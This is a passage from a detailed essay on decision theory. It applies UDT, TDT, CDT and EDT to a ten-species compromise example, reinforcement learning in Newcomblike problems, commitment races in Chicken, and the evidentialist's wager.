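The threshold falls because humanity now gives weight to universes with fewer human worlds. About 35 per cent of universes have none, but humanity's policy still matters there if aliens run the same computation. Humanity knows that it isn't in such a universe, just as an agent that has seen heads knows that the coin didn't land tails. Ignoring its position also lowers the value of universal selfishness from 27.1 to 19, while universal compromise is still worth 30.

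Setting aside f_0 as well would be a much bigger step. With one world of each species, the totals are as follows.

| What all ten worlds do | Total by f_0 | Average of the totals by f_0 to f_9 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow S_0 | 100 | 19 |
| Follow their own best strategies | 19 | 19 |
| Compromise | 30 | 30 |

Judged by f_0 alone, the best policy is for every species to choose S_0. Humanity can't bring this about even if all ten species share its computation, because each species inputs its own utility function, and for species 3 the computation won't return S_0. Judged by the average of the ten functions, compromise (C) is clearly best. One could argue that a truly updateless humanity must therefore compromise, since it would have chosen C before it knew which species it was.

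That conclusion needs a premise that UDT doesn't contain. UDT's prior is over how the programs that make up the world will run, and the utility function that scores those runs is fixed. The commitment argument doesn't extend to values either. Before the coin toss, an agent wanted to commit to paying, but nothing in Giles's story implies that humanity ever wanted to maximise the average of the ten totals.

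One could add the moral premise that humanity should be impartial between the ten functions. Humanity would then score every world by the average of the ten, which is 1.9 for a world that follows any one species' best strategy and 3 for a world that compromises. C would be better on humanity's own world whatever the aliens do, so d would no longer matter. The dilemma disappears because the outcomes are valued differently, as a prisoner's dilemma does when the prisoners care enough about each other.

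The added premise could instead be about decisions. Before humanity worked out its utility function, it may have thought each of the ten equally likely to be its own, and perhaps it should plan as if it still did. But even then it could plan to wait, discover its function and follow the matching strategy, which would be worth 10 on its own world, while C would be worth 3. The expected utilities are again 19 + 18q_S and 12 + 18q_C, so C would still be better only if the dependence were above 7/18. The dependence might well be higher than before, because species that don't yet know their values have much the same information, but only if the aliens also planned as if they didn't know theirs.

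Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) explains why humanity can't count on that. Some moral theories ask people to choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Demski argues that if you stay behind your own veil, you can't tell which veil everyone else is behind. Each of Giles's ten species would have to forget its own values but remember its simulations, because without them it wouldn't know that there are ten utility functions or that C suits them all. Nothing guarantees that all ten would forget and remember the same things.

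Averaging also requires a common scale. If we multiply every figure in f_0 by 3, humanity's preferences stay the same, but universal S_0 now averages 39 and universal compromise averages 36.

Even with an agreed scale, averaging can sacrifice one set of values to another. In an example from *Geometric UDT*, a machine assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: that humans value rainbows, and that they value puppies. On each hypothesis, humans also care about what the machine would do in the possible world where the other hypothesis is true. (Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors", and the ten species have similar values, because they care about distant worlds.) Rainbows are easier to make, so making them in both worlds has an expected value of 100, compared with 90 for making puppies in both and 95 for giving each world what its humans want. A UDT machine therefore makes rainbows even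 after it has learned that humans want puppies. One commenter accepted this, reasoning that if humans care equally about both worlds on either hypothesis, the machine may as well make whatever is easier to make. Demski replied that people have true values, whatever these turn out to be, and that ignoring them would be a catastrophe for people who love puppies.

### Two designers and their programs

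In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai posed a puzzle about whether a program should reason differently from its designer. Omega asks two skilled people to each write a program. Each program first faces some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then the two play one prisoner's dilemma against each other. Neither program can read the other's code. Each designer's utility is their own program's total score.

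Dai thought that the designers would defect if they played the dilemma themselves, so they would want their programs to defect too. But if both programs follow TDT, and this is common knowledge, they will cooperate. Each designer would have to add an exception for this one game, which suggests that something is wrong with the theory. Dai tried to avoid exceptions by having a program act as its creator would have specified if the creator had used their own decision theory to fill in a complete table of responses. A program whose designer uses causal decision theory would then take one box in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

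Yudkowsky denied that the designers' choices were independent. The choices are physically separate, but Dai was predicting that almost any sensible designer would choose defection, and anyone who predicts this is already treating the choices as logically connected. Dai answered with a designer who has a brain lesion that makes him defect without knowing it. If everyone else cooperates, this designer does best. Another participant replied that the designer was merely lucky, because someone who gave himself such a lesion on purpose would be choosing to defect.

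The answer depends on how closely the designers' choices are linked. With the payoffs from Dai's earlier game against TDT agents, cooperation is better if d exceeds 0.2. If the designers' choices are independent, their programs should defect as well, even if the rest of the code is identical, because either designer could have added an exception. Yudkowsky's description of TDT allows for this, since a TDT program will defect if it thinks the other designer probably expected to get away with an exception and wrote one in.

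Dai extended the argument to aliens, arguing that evolution doesn't produce TDT, so few designers anywhere in the universe are likely to follow it. A TDT program that knows nothing about an alien program's creator should therefore probably defect against it. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution was unlikely to produce TDT, because natural selection rarely deals with one-time dilemmas that have no later effects, but he expected many different kinds of agent to arrive at the theory through reflection. For the ten species, they disagreed about the size of s, the probability that a counterpart runs humanity's computation, and neither had any data.

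### Racing to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. According to Demski's 2019 post, a UDT agent has the advantage over an agent that updates. The UDT agent can adopt a policy of driving straight, and the other agent, knowing this, does best to swerve. If two UDT agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before taking account of the other's, which Demski calls a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

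Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin assign payoffs to the game in a 2023 LessWrong post. Alice faces a predictor that swerves if it expects her to drive on regardless, and otherwise drives straight at her. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. A policy of never swerving is therefore worth 0, and a policy of swerving when the predictor doesn't is worth −1. But if the predictor has probability p of being "crazy" and never swerving, Alice's policy of never swerving is worth −10p, so she should adopt it only if p is below one tenth.

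Suppose two people like Alice meet, and each is confident that the other will adapt. Both commit to driving straight, and both get −10. Finding out about the other's commitment doesn't help, because each has adopted a policy of ignoring such news.

A commenter on Demski's post thought that an updateless agent could prevent this by deliberately crashing into anyone who had become reckless to exploit it, since clever opponents would then have no reason to become reckless. The reply was that the agent would have to ignore even what it had proved about its opponent, and that nobody knows how to design such an agent in general. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among the unsolved problems.

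The ten species can't observe one another's commitments, but they could still race to commit by reasoning about them. This would do little harm if C is the only compromise. If other compromises each favoured a particular species, every species might settle on the one that suited it best and expect the rest to accept it.

### Updating on some things

An agent that commits itself early may not yet have thought of something important. Suppose Alice decides not to swerve without ever having considered crazy predictors, and the possibility occurs to her only when she sees the other car coming straight at her. A "closed-minded" agent, in the terminology of Macé and colleagues, would keep to the plan. An "open-minded" agent asks what prior it should have had if it had known of every possibility it is now aware of, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have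 given the crazy type a probability of one half, never swerving would have been worth −5, so she swerves. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't change the probabilities in response to seeing the predictor drive straight on. She would still refuse to swerve if she thought she should have given the crazy type a probability of only 0.05.

A normal predictor can exploit her open mind by driving straight on so that she will think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1, when a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues argue that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from such exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy. One of them later added, in a comment on Demski's 2024 post, that an agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors. On this approach, humanity could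 abandon a commitment to S_0 that it made before it had thought of aliens, but it would then have to decide what probability it should have given to the aliens compromising.

Demski's post describes an agent that follows UDT but eventually updates its prior on every piece of evidence, after a delay. If the delay were a year, the agent would pay Omega every week for a year and then stop, though it would pay again if Omega tossed a new coin. It would also stop taking the lizards into account once it had known for long enough that it was on Earth. But it would be dynamically inconsistent, because before the toss it would have preferred to bind itself to pay forever. Demski doesn't specify how long the delay should be, or insist that a rational agent must learn this way.

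The bargaining method in *Geometric UDT* also applies to the ten species. Suppose humanity treats each species it might have been as a party to a negotiation, with universal selfishness, worth 19 to each, as the fallback. Universal compromise gives every party a gain of 11. Universal S_0 gives one party a gain of 81 but leaves each of the others 9 worse off, so they would reject it. Multiplying f_0 by 3 doesn't change this result, so the bargain doesn't require a common scale. But humanity only imagines this negotiation, and the real aliens take no part in it. Unless enough of them reach the same agreement in the same way, humanity loses by keeping its side.

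## Can experience settle which probabilities are right?

Humanity would not need most of these arguments if it could find out how the aliens' choices vary with its own. But humanity will have followed only one of the two strategies, so even a complete report from the other worlds would be evidence about only one of q_C and q_S.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that experience cannot settle the dispute between EDT, CDT and TDT, and calls all three "eternally unfalsifiable". An agent observes only what follows the act it performs, and a careful follower of any of the three theories can predict that correctly. The theories disagree about what would have followed the other acts. If the agent is a deterministic computation, it could never have performed those acts, so no observation will show what they would have led to.

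### Three tests

Yudkowsky describes tests that supporters of each theory might propose. An evidentialist would look at people who chose differently. In the chewing-gum example, where a gene causes both a taste for gum and throat abscesses, someone who avoids gum can count the abscesses among people who chew it. Supporters of CDT and TDT reject this comparison because most chewers have the gene. Yudkowsky then supposes that abscesses are merely painful and may appear on any day. Someone without the gene could chew gum for a few months and would get slightly fewer abscesses than before, not the large number that chewers generally get. An evidentialist can reply that this person has learned something about their genes, so their conditional probabilities have changed.

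A supporter of TDT would ask a causal agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem just once, out of curiosity, to see whether the box is empty. But the causal agent also expects to find the million that time, since a good predictor will have foreseen its curiosity. It will add that taking both boxes would have earned it $1,000 more.

A causal decision theorist would have an outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the button for one box. The agent was going to take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets nothing, as CDT implies. A supporter of TDT will object that nobody decided to take one box. The disputed connection runs from the agent's decision process to the prediction, and the outside force bypasses that process. The test is like painting a new number on one calculator's screen to find out whether two calculators must agree.

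Someone who could see all ten worlds could run similar tests on Giles's species. They could check whether civilisations that compromise tend to have counterparts that compromise, persuade humanity to compromise when it had meant to be selfish, or send a saboteur to make humanity follow S_0 after it had decided on C. The sabotage would raise humanity's total by exactly 7. The three tests could all be run correctly and still give three different values of d.

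Yudkowsky still thinks that TDT has an advantage. A timeless agent expects the same result from an act whether it is only considering the act or trying it. A causal agent that normally takes both boxes predicts that this will yield $1,000. If it takes one box out of curiosity, it has to change its prediction and say that both boxes would have yielded $1,001,000 this time. Yudkowsky remarks that we don't let physicists change their predictions when we tell them that we plan an unusual experiment. I don't find the comparison decisive, because the causal agent's own curiosity is evidence about what is in the box, which gives it a reason to change its prediction.

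Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box on 63 of 100 past occasions, and a causal agent uses this rate as its probability that the box is full. The agent will take both boxes and also stake $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full, since it expects an average profit of $215. But the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that the agent would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty, so the agent loses the $100. After a few such losses, it should learn to predict its own choice before estimating the probability, but it can still use the same estimate to evaluate both taking one box and taking two.

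### What an average of past payoffs contains

An agent might try to avoid the dispute by never stating any probabilities. It could play the same game many times, record the average payoff that followed each act, and prefer the act with the higher average. These averages don't reveal their weights, but in a simple case we can see how the weights enter them.

Suppose a program plays the ten-species game repeatedly in humanity's place and sees the total F_0 after each round. It compromises with probability x. The nine counterparts know x from reading the program, and each also compromises with probability x. They can't foresee which act the program will randomly draw in a given round.

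When the program compromises, it gets 12 plus 2 for each counterpart that also compromises. On average 9x of them do, so its average payoff for C approaches 12 + 18x. Its average for S_0 approaches 19 + 18x. If x is one half, these averages approach 21 and 28. Nothing in the program's memory refers to the counterparts, but an average weights each payoff by how often it occurred, which depends on how often the counterparts compromised. The program has therefore used a probability of one half without representing it anywhere.

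Because S_0 has the higher average, the program lowers x. The counterparts then compromise less often, and both averages fall. When x is close to zero, S_0 yields about 19 and an occasional trial of C about 12. A program that always compromised would get 30, but isolated trials don't show this, because the counterparts respond to the program's policy and one trial hardly changes that policy.

Now suppose the counterparts can foresee each draw and always match it. The average for C is then 30 and the average for S_0 is 19, so the same program, with the same learning rule, learns to compromise. Its averages now reflect a dependence of 1 instead of 0, only because the counterparts can predict its draws.

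The averages can also be misleading while the policy is changing. Suppose again that the counterparts know only x, and that the program plays 100 rounds with x = 0.9 and then 100 with x = 0.1.

| | First 100 rounds | Second 100 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for C | 28.2 (90 rounds) | 13.8 (10 rounds) | 26.8 |
| Average for S_0 | 35.2 (10 rounds) | 20.8 (90 rounds) | 22.2 |

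S_0 is better by 7 in each half but worse by about 4.5 overall, because the program mostly tried C when the counterparts were generous. The death rates for chewing gum reverse in the same way, with the gene in place of the policy. A program that gives more weight to recent rounds will eventually correct the error if its policy stops changing.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners like this in general. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state of the environment depend only on the current state and the act. Bell and colleagues let both also depend on the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it would choose each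 act. They call the result a Newcomblike decision process.

The motivating example is a self-driving car. If a manufacturer ran a trial in which the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, the results would probably favour careful driving. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they are timid, other drivers cut them off, and journeys take much longer. The manufacturer needs to know the effect of a careful policy, including how other drivers respond to it, but the trial measures only the effect of a careful act.

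In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with that same probability. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to take one box, even though at every value of p taking both is better by 5.

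The learners in the paper are value-based: they estimate the future reward from each act in each state and choose by these estimates. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one, meaning that every act the policy uses is among the best available to an agent that follows it. If some other act were better, its estimate would eventually be higher, and a learner that increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate would move away from the policy. The estimates become accurate under several standard algorithms, as long as the learner never stops exploring, adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and faces rewards that change continuously with its policy.

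In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so the learner gets 5 when it could have had 10. In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, which would make everyone in Giles's species selfish.

Experience does not always favour CDT. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that the predictor fails to anticipate. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version. With 90 per cent accuracy and the usual payoffs, the average payoffs approach $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so the learner takes one. When the predictor responds only to the learner's policy, a learner that stops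 exploring too early may also settle on one box, because its estimate for taking both is no longer accurate.

Several policies may also be ratifiable. Suppose two players with the same policy each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. A learner that has settled on b has accurate estimates and no reason to switch, even though both players would get twice as much if they always chose a.

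### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even split between the two cities. One common kind of learner chooses the act with the highest estimated utility, except in occasional random trials. It can never split its choices evenly, so it keeps switching which city it favours.

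Another common design, the softmax learner, gives every act some probability and increasingly favours those with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, while escaping is still worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. The learner reliably reached this policy if the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough.

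Even this design can fail. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often. Whenever the learner gets close to that policy, its estimates push it away, and they prove that under fairly general conditions the learner almost surely never settles. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities and losing subtracts ten times as much reward as winning adds. In their simulations, a learner of the first kind moved from one favourite act to another in ever longer cycles, so that even the share of rounds in which it chose each act seemed never to converge. Such a learner's averages are always partly out of date and don't correspond to any fixed set of probability weights.

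### Averages for acts and averages for policies

The learner in the ten-species game kept one average for C and one for S_0. A programmer could have had it keep an average for each policy. It would compromise in every round for a thousand rounds, follow S_0 in every round for another thousand, and record averages of 30 for the first policy and 19 for the second. Bell and colleagues cite work by Max Albert and Ronald Heiner, and by Oesterheld, in which learners that assign values to policies come to choose the one with the highest evidential expected utility.

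Both programs keep accurate records of the same counterparts. One calculates a value of 19 for S_0 and 12 for C, while the other calculates 19 for S_0 and 30 for C. The programmer determined which result each program would reach by choosing, before the first round, what it would average.

Vanessa Kosoy makes a more optimistic case for learning in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), a LessWrong post. Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to separate choosing from learning a model of the world, because a type of model is meaningful only together with an algorithm for learning it. If Newcomb's problem is repeated, a reinforcement learner will come to take one box because doing so gets it more money. Its learned model will treat taking one box as the cause of the money, whatever the physics may be. But Kosoy also says that if the predictor only analyses the agent's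 source code and ignores what the agent actually does, the learner will come to take both boxes. This agrees with the results of Bell and colleagues.

Repetition can also change the problem. As Yudkowsky notes, a causal agent may take one box if the predictor relies on its past behaviour, because giving up $1,000 now makes a million more likely in the next round. The agent's choice affects the next round through its reputation, which is ordinary causation. This incentive disappears if everyone knows which round is the last. The agent will take both boxes in that round and the predictor will expect it, so the agent has no reason to take only one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Humanity chooses only once and no alien will ever hear of its choice, so it has no reputation to protect.

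Kosoy doubts that any agent could learn Omega's rule in counterfactual mugging from observation, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. A learner that averages the payoffs it observes after each act would count paying as a $100 loss, since the $10,000 arrives only in rounds when Omega asks for nothing. Kosoy suggests letting the agent commit before the toss, so that it can observe what follows each commitment. Abram Demski replies that an agent might make foolish commitments before it has learned enough to make good ones, and Kosoy agrees that commitments would have to expire.

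XOR blackmail, a case that counts against EDT, shows how much can depend on the learner's method. A reliable predictor sends you a letter demanding money if either your house has termites or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. But among people who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites and those who refuse do, so EDT recommends paying.

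Suppose that in each round termites appear with probability p and cause a loss of c. Kosoy considers two partial models, neither of which predicts when letters will arrive. In the first, termites appear with probability p whatever the agent does. In the second, termites never appear if the agent pays. Kosoy notes that the agent's observations would be consistent with the second model too, although it misdescribes the physical causes. Under the first model, the agent can guarantee an average loss of no more than pc by refusing to pay. Under the second, it can guarantee only that the loss won't exceed c, because the letter might never arrive, and then it would have no chance to pay. Kosoy's learner follows the model with the better guarantee, so it refuses. This rule seems sensible, but it chooses between models that the evidence hasn't separated.

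### Rewards that someone calculates

Rewards may also come from an overseer who judges each act, instead of directly from the world as they have so far. Oesterheld considered such cases in a 2019 paper on approval-directed agents, which try to maximise the overseer's score. As Bell and colleagues explain, the overseer may base the score on beliefs about the world instead of on its true state. The overseer then calculates scores using its own decision theory, separate from the agent's, and this theory can determine what the agent does.

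In the ten-species example, an overseer who thinks that the aliens will choose as humanity does will give C a score of 30 and S_0 a score of 19. An overseer who thinks that each alien species compromises with probability one half, whatever humanity does, will give them 21 and 28. A learner trained by the first overseer will compromise, and a learner trained by the second will be selfish. Each learner's experience will confirm its estimates perfectly, although neither has observed anything about aliens. If the overseer could see all ten worlds and report the total, the overseer's theory would have no such influence. But nobody in Giles's story can see them, so any score for humanity's choice would have to be calculated using somebody's value of d.

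In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2021), Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard for agents that face a long series of decisions and can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. The agent considers hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a prediction of its reward. To meet the standard, the agent must keep testing these hypotheses and follow the ones that predict high rewards and prove accurate.

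Suppose such an agent meets a predictor that foresees each of its choices. The hypothesis that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 will fail whenever the agent tests it, while the hypothesis that taking one box yields about $1,000,000 will succeed. The agent doesn't need a probability for what would have happened if it had chosen otherwise. But a causal decision theorist can accept these results and still say that the agent gave up $1,000 each time it took one box, so the approach relies on a standard of success that one side of the dispute rejects. It also requires many similar decisions with visible results, and humanity has only one decision, whose results it can't see.

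### Choosing while unsure: the evidentialist's wager

Humanity may therefore have to choose without knowing which theory is right. Let c be its credence that the aliens' choices depend fully on its own in the sense that matters for decisions, and 1 − c its credence that they don't depend on it at all. In the second case, let q be the probability that each of them compromises. With one world of each species, the averages are

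C: 30c + (1 − c)(12 + 18q),

S_0: 19c + (1 − c)(19 + 18q).

The terms in q cancel. Compromise gains 11 in the first case and loses 7 in the second, so it is better if 11c exceeds 7(1 − c), that is, if c exceeds 7/18, or about 0.39.

With n other worlds, species drawn at random and full dependence for all of them alike, compromise gains 1.1n − 7 in the first case and still loses 7 in the second. The condition becomes

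c > 7/(1.1n).

| Other worlds | Credence in full dependence needed for compromise |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000064 |

These are the earlier thresholds for d, with c in its place. But c can also include uncertainty about which decision theory is right. Humanity might know exactly how the aliens reason and be sure that their choices will match its own, but still not know whether a match without causal influence is a reason to compromise. The calculation treats this uncertainty as if it were about facts.

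MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend this treatment for altruistic agents in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. In their main example, one box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and a predictor has put ten doses in a second box if it foresaw that you would leave the first. You can take both boxes or only the second. CDT recommends taking both, and under CDT at most one life is at stake. Under EDT, far more than ten lives may be at stake, because the universe is probably very large and contains many people like you who face similar choices, and your decision is evidence about theirs. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that if you have some credence in each theory, you should usually act as EDT recommends, even if you think CDT is considerably more likely to be right. They add that the argument works equally well for functional decision theory.

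The wager requires altruism because someone who only wanted money for themselves wouldn't care what distant people received. Giles's species satisfy this condition by stipulation. The wager also relies on hedging, which means giving weight to a theory you think is probably false when much more is at stake under it. MacAskill and colleagues offer several reasons to hedge. In one of their cases, the transparent box is empty, so CDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking two, while EDT strongly favours taking one. Someone with 90 per cent credence in CDT would lose nothing by taking one box, and it seems odd to tell them that taking both would be just as good.

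Another reason is that learning which decision theory is correct seems valuable. Suppose a book from the year 10,000 contains a proof of the correct theory, and you can read it for $5 before choosing between the boxes of medicine. Most of us would think it reckless not to buy it. But if you ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, buying the book wastes $5, because under either theory it would be better to make the right choice at once. MacAskill and colleagues also report a survey in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT.

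MacAskill and colleagues admit that hedging leads to a regress. To weigh two theories against each other, you need a second-order theory about how to weigh them, and you should presumably be uncertain about that too. One rival second-order view is that you should just follow the theory you have most confidence in. Someone who accepted this view and thought CDT 60 per cent likely to be right would choose S_0 however many worlds there were. They assume that the regress has some solution, and argue only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

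### Comparing the stakes

The wager also requires a common scale. When people are uncertain between moral theories, it is often unclear how to compare an act's importance under each theory. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is much easier here because EDT and CDT differ only in their probabilities, so one can calculate both expected utilities with the same value function and compare the differences. For humanity and 1,000 other worlds, compromise is better by 1,093 at full dependence, and S_0 is better by 7 at no dependence. Giles's value figures suit this comparison because everyone in the dispute accepts them.

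One might object that this scale favours EDT. If we compared total and average utilitarianism by making them agree about a world with one person, total utilitarianism would count for more in every larger world, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the comparison. MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale can also make the stakes higher for CDT. Suppose one box holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and a 99 per cent reliable predictor has put $20,000 in a second, opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and always chooses as you do. He gives his money to a cause that works against your charity, so that each dollar he gives cancels out one of yours. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000 with or without the twin. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is better by $9,600 without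 the twin but by only $4,800 with him.

Among Giles's random worlds, those that share humanity's values have a similar effect, because humanity loses whenever one of them compromises along with it.

### Very small credences

Someone might avoid the wager by giving EDT no credence. The LessWrong post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives …* proposes this, arguing that EDT's answer in XOR blackmail is obviously wrong. A commenter thought this standard too strict, since no decision theory would receive any credence unless the problems were somehow restricted to fair ones. Even if the post is right about EDT, the same objection doesn't apply to TDT, because paying has no effect on the termites under TDT. Humanity could therefore reject EDT entirely and still face the wager because of its credence in TDT.

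A very small credence is enough only if the stakes are large. Another commenter in that discussion considers a 0.01 per cent chance of getting $1,000,000 by taking one box. That chance is worth $100 on average, so the commenter would rather have the certain $1,000. Among Giles's species, the same credence would favour compromise if there were more than about 64,000 other worlds. In a large enough universe, someone who was almost certain that CDT was correct would have to act against it every time because of a doubt too small to estimate with confidence.

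MacAskill and colleagues don't go this far. Their premise about hedging applies when your credences in the theories "aren't very different", so it could cover someone who thinks CDT is twice as likely as EDT, but would hardly cover someone who thinks CDT is ten thousand times as likely. They don't say exactly where hedging should stop. The formula fails if the universe is infinite, which they note several leading cosmological theories imply, because the sum F_0 is then infinite whether or not humanity compromises.
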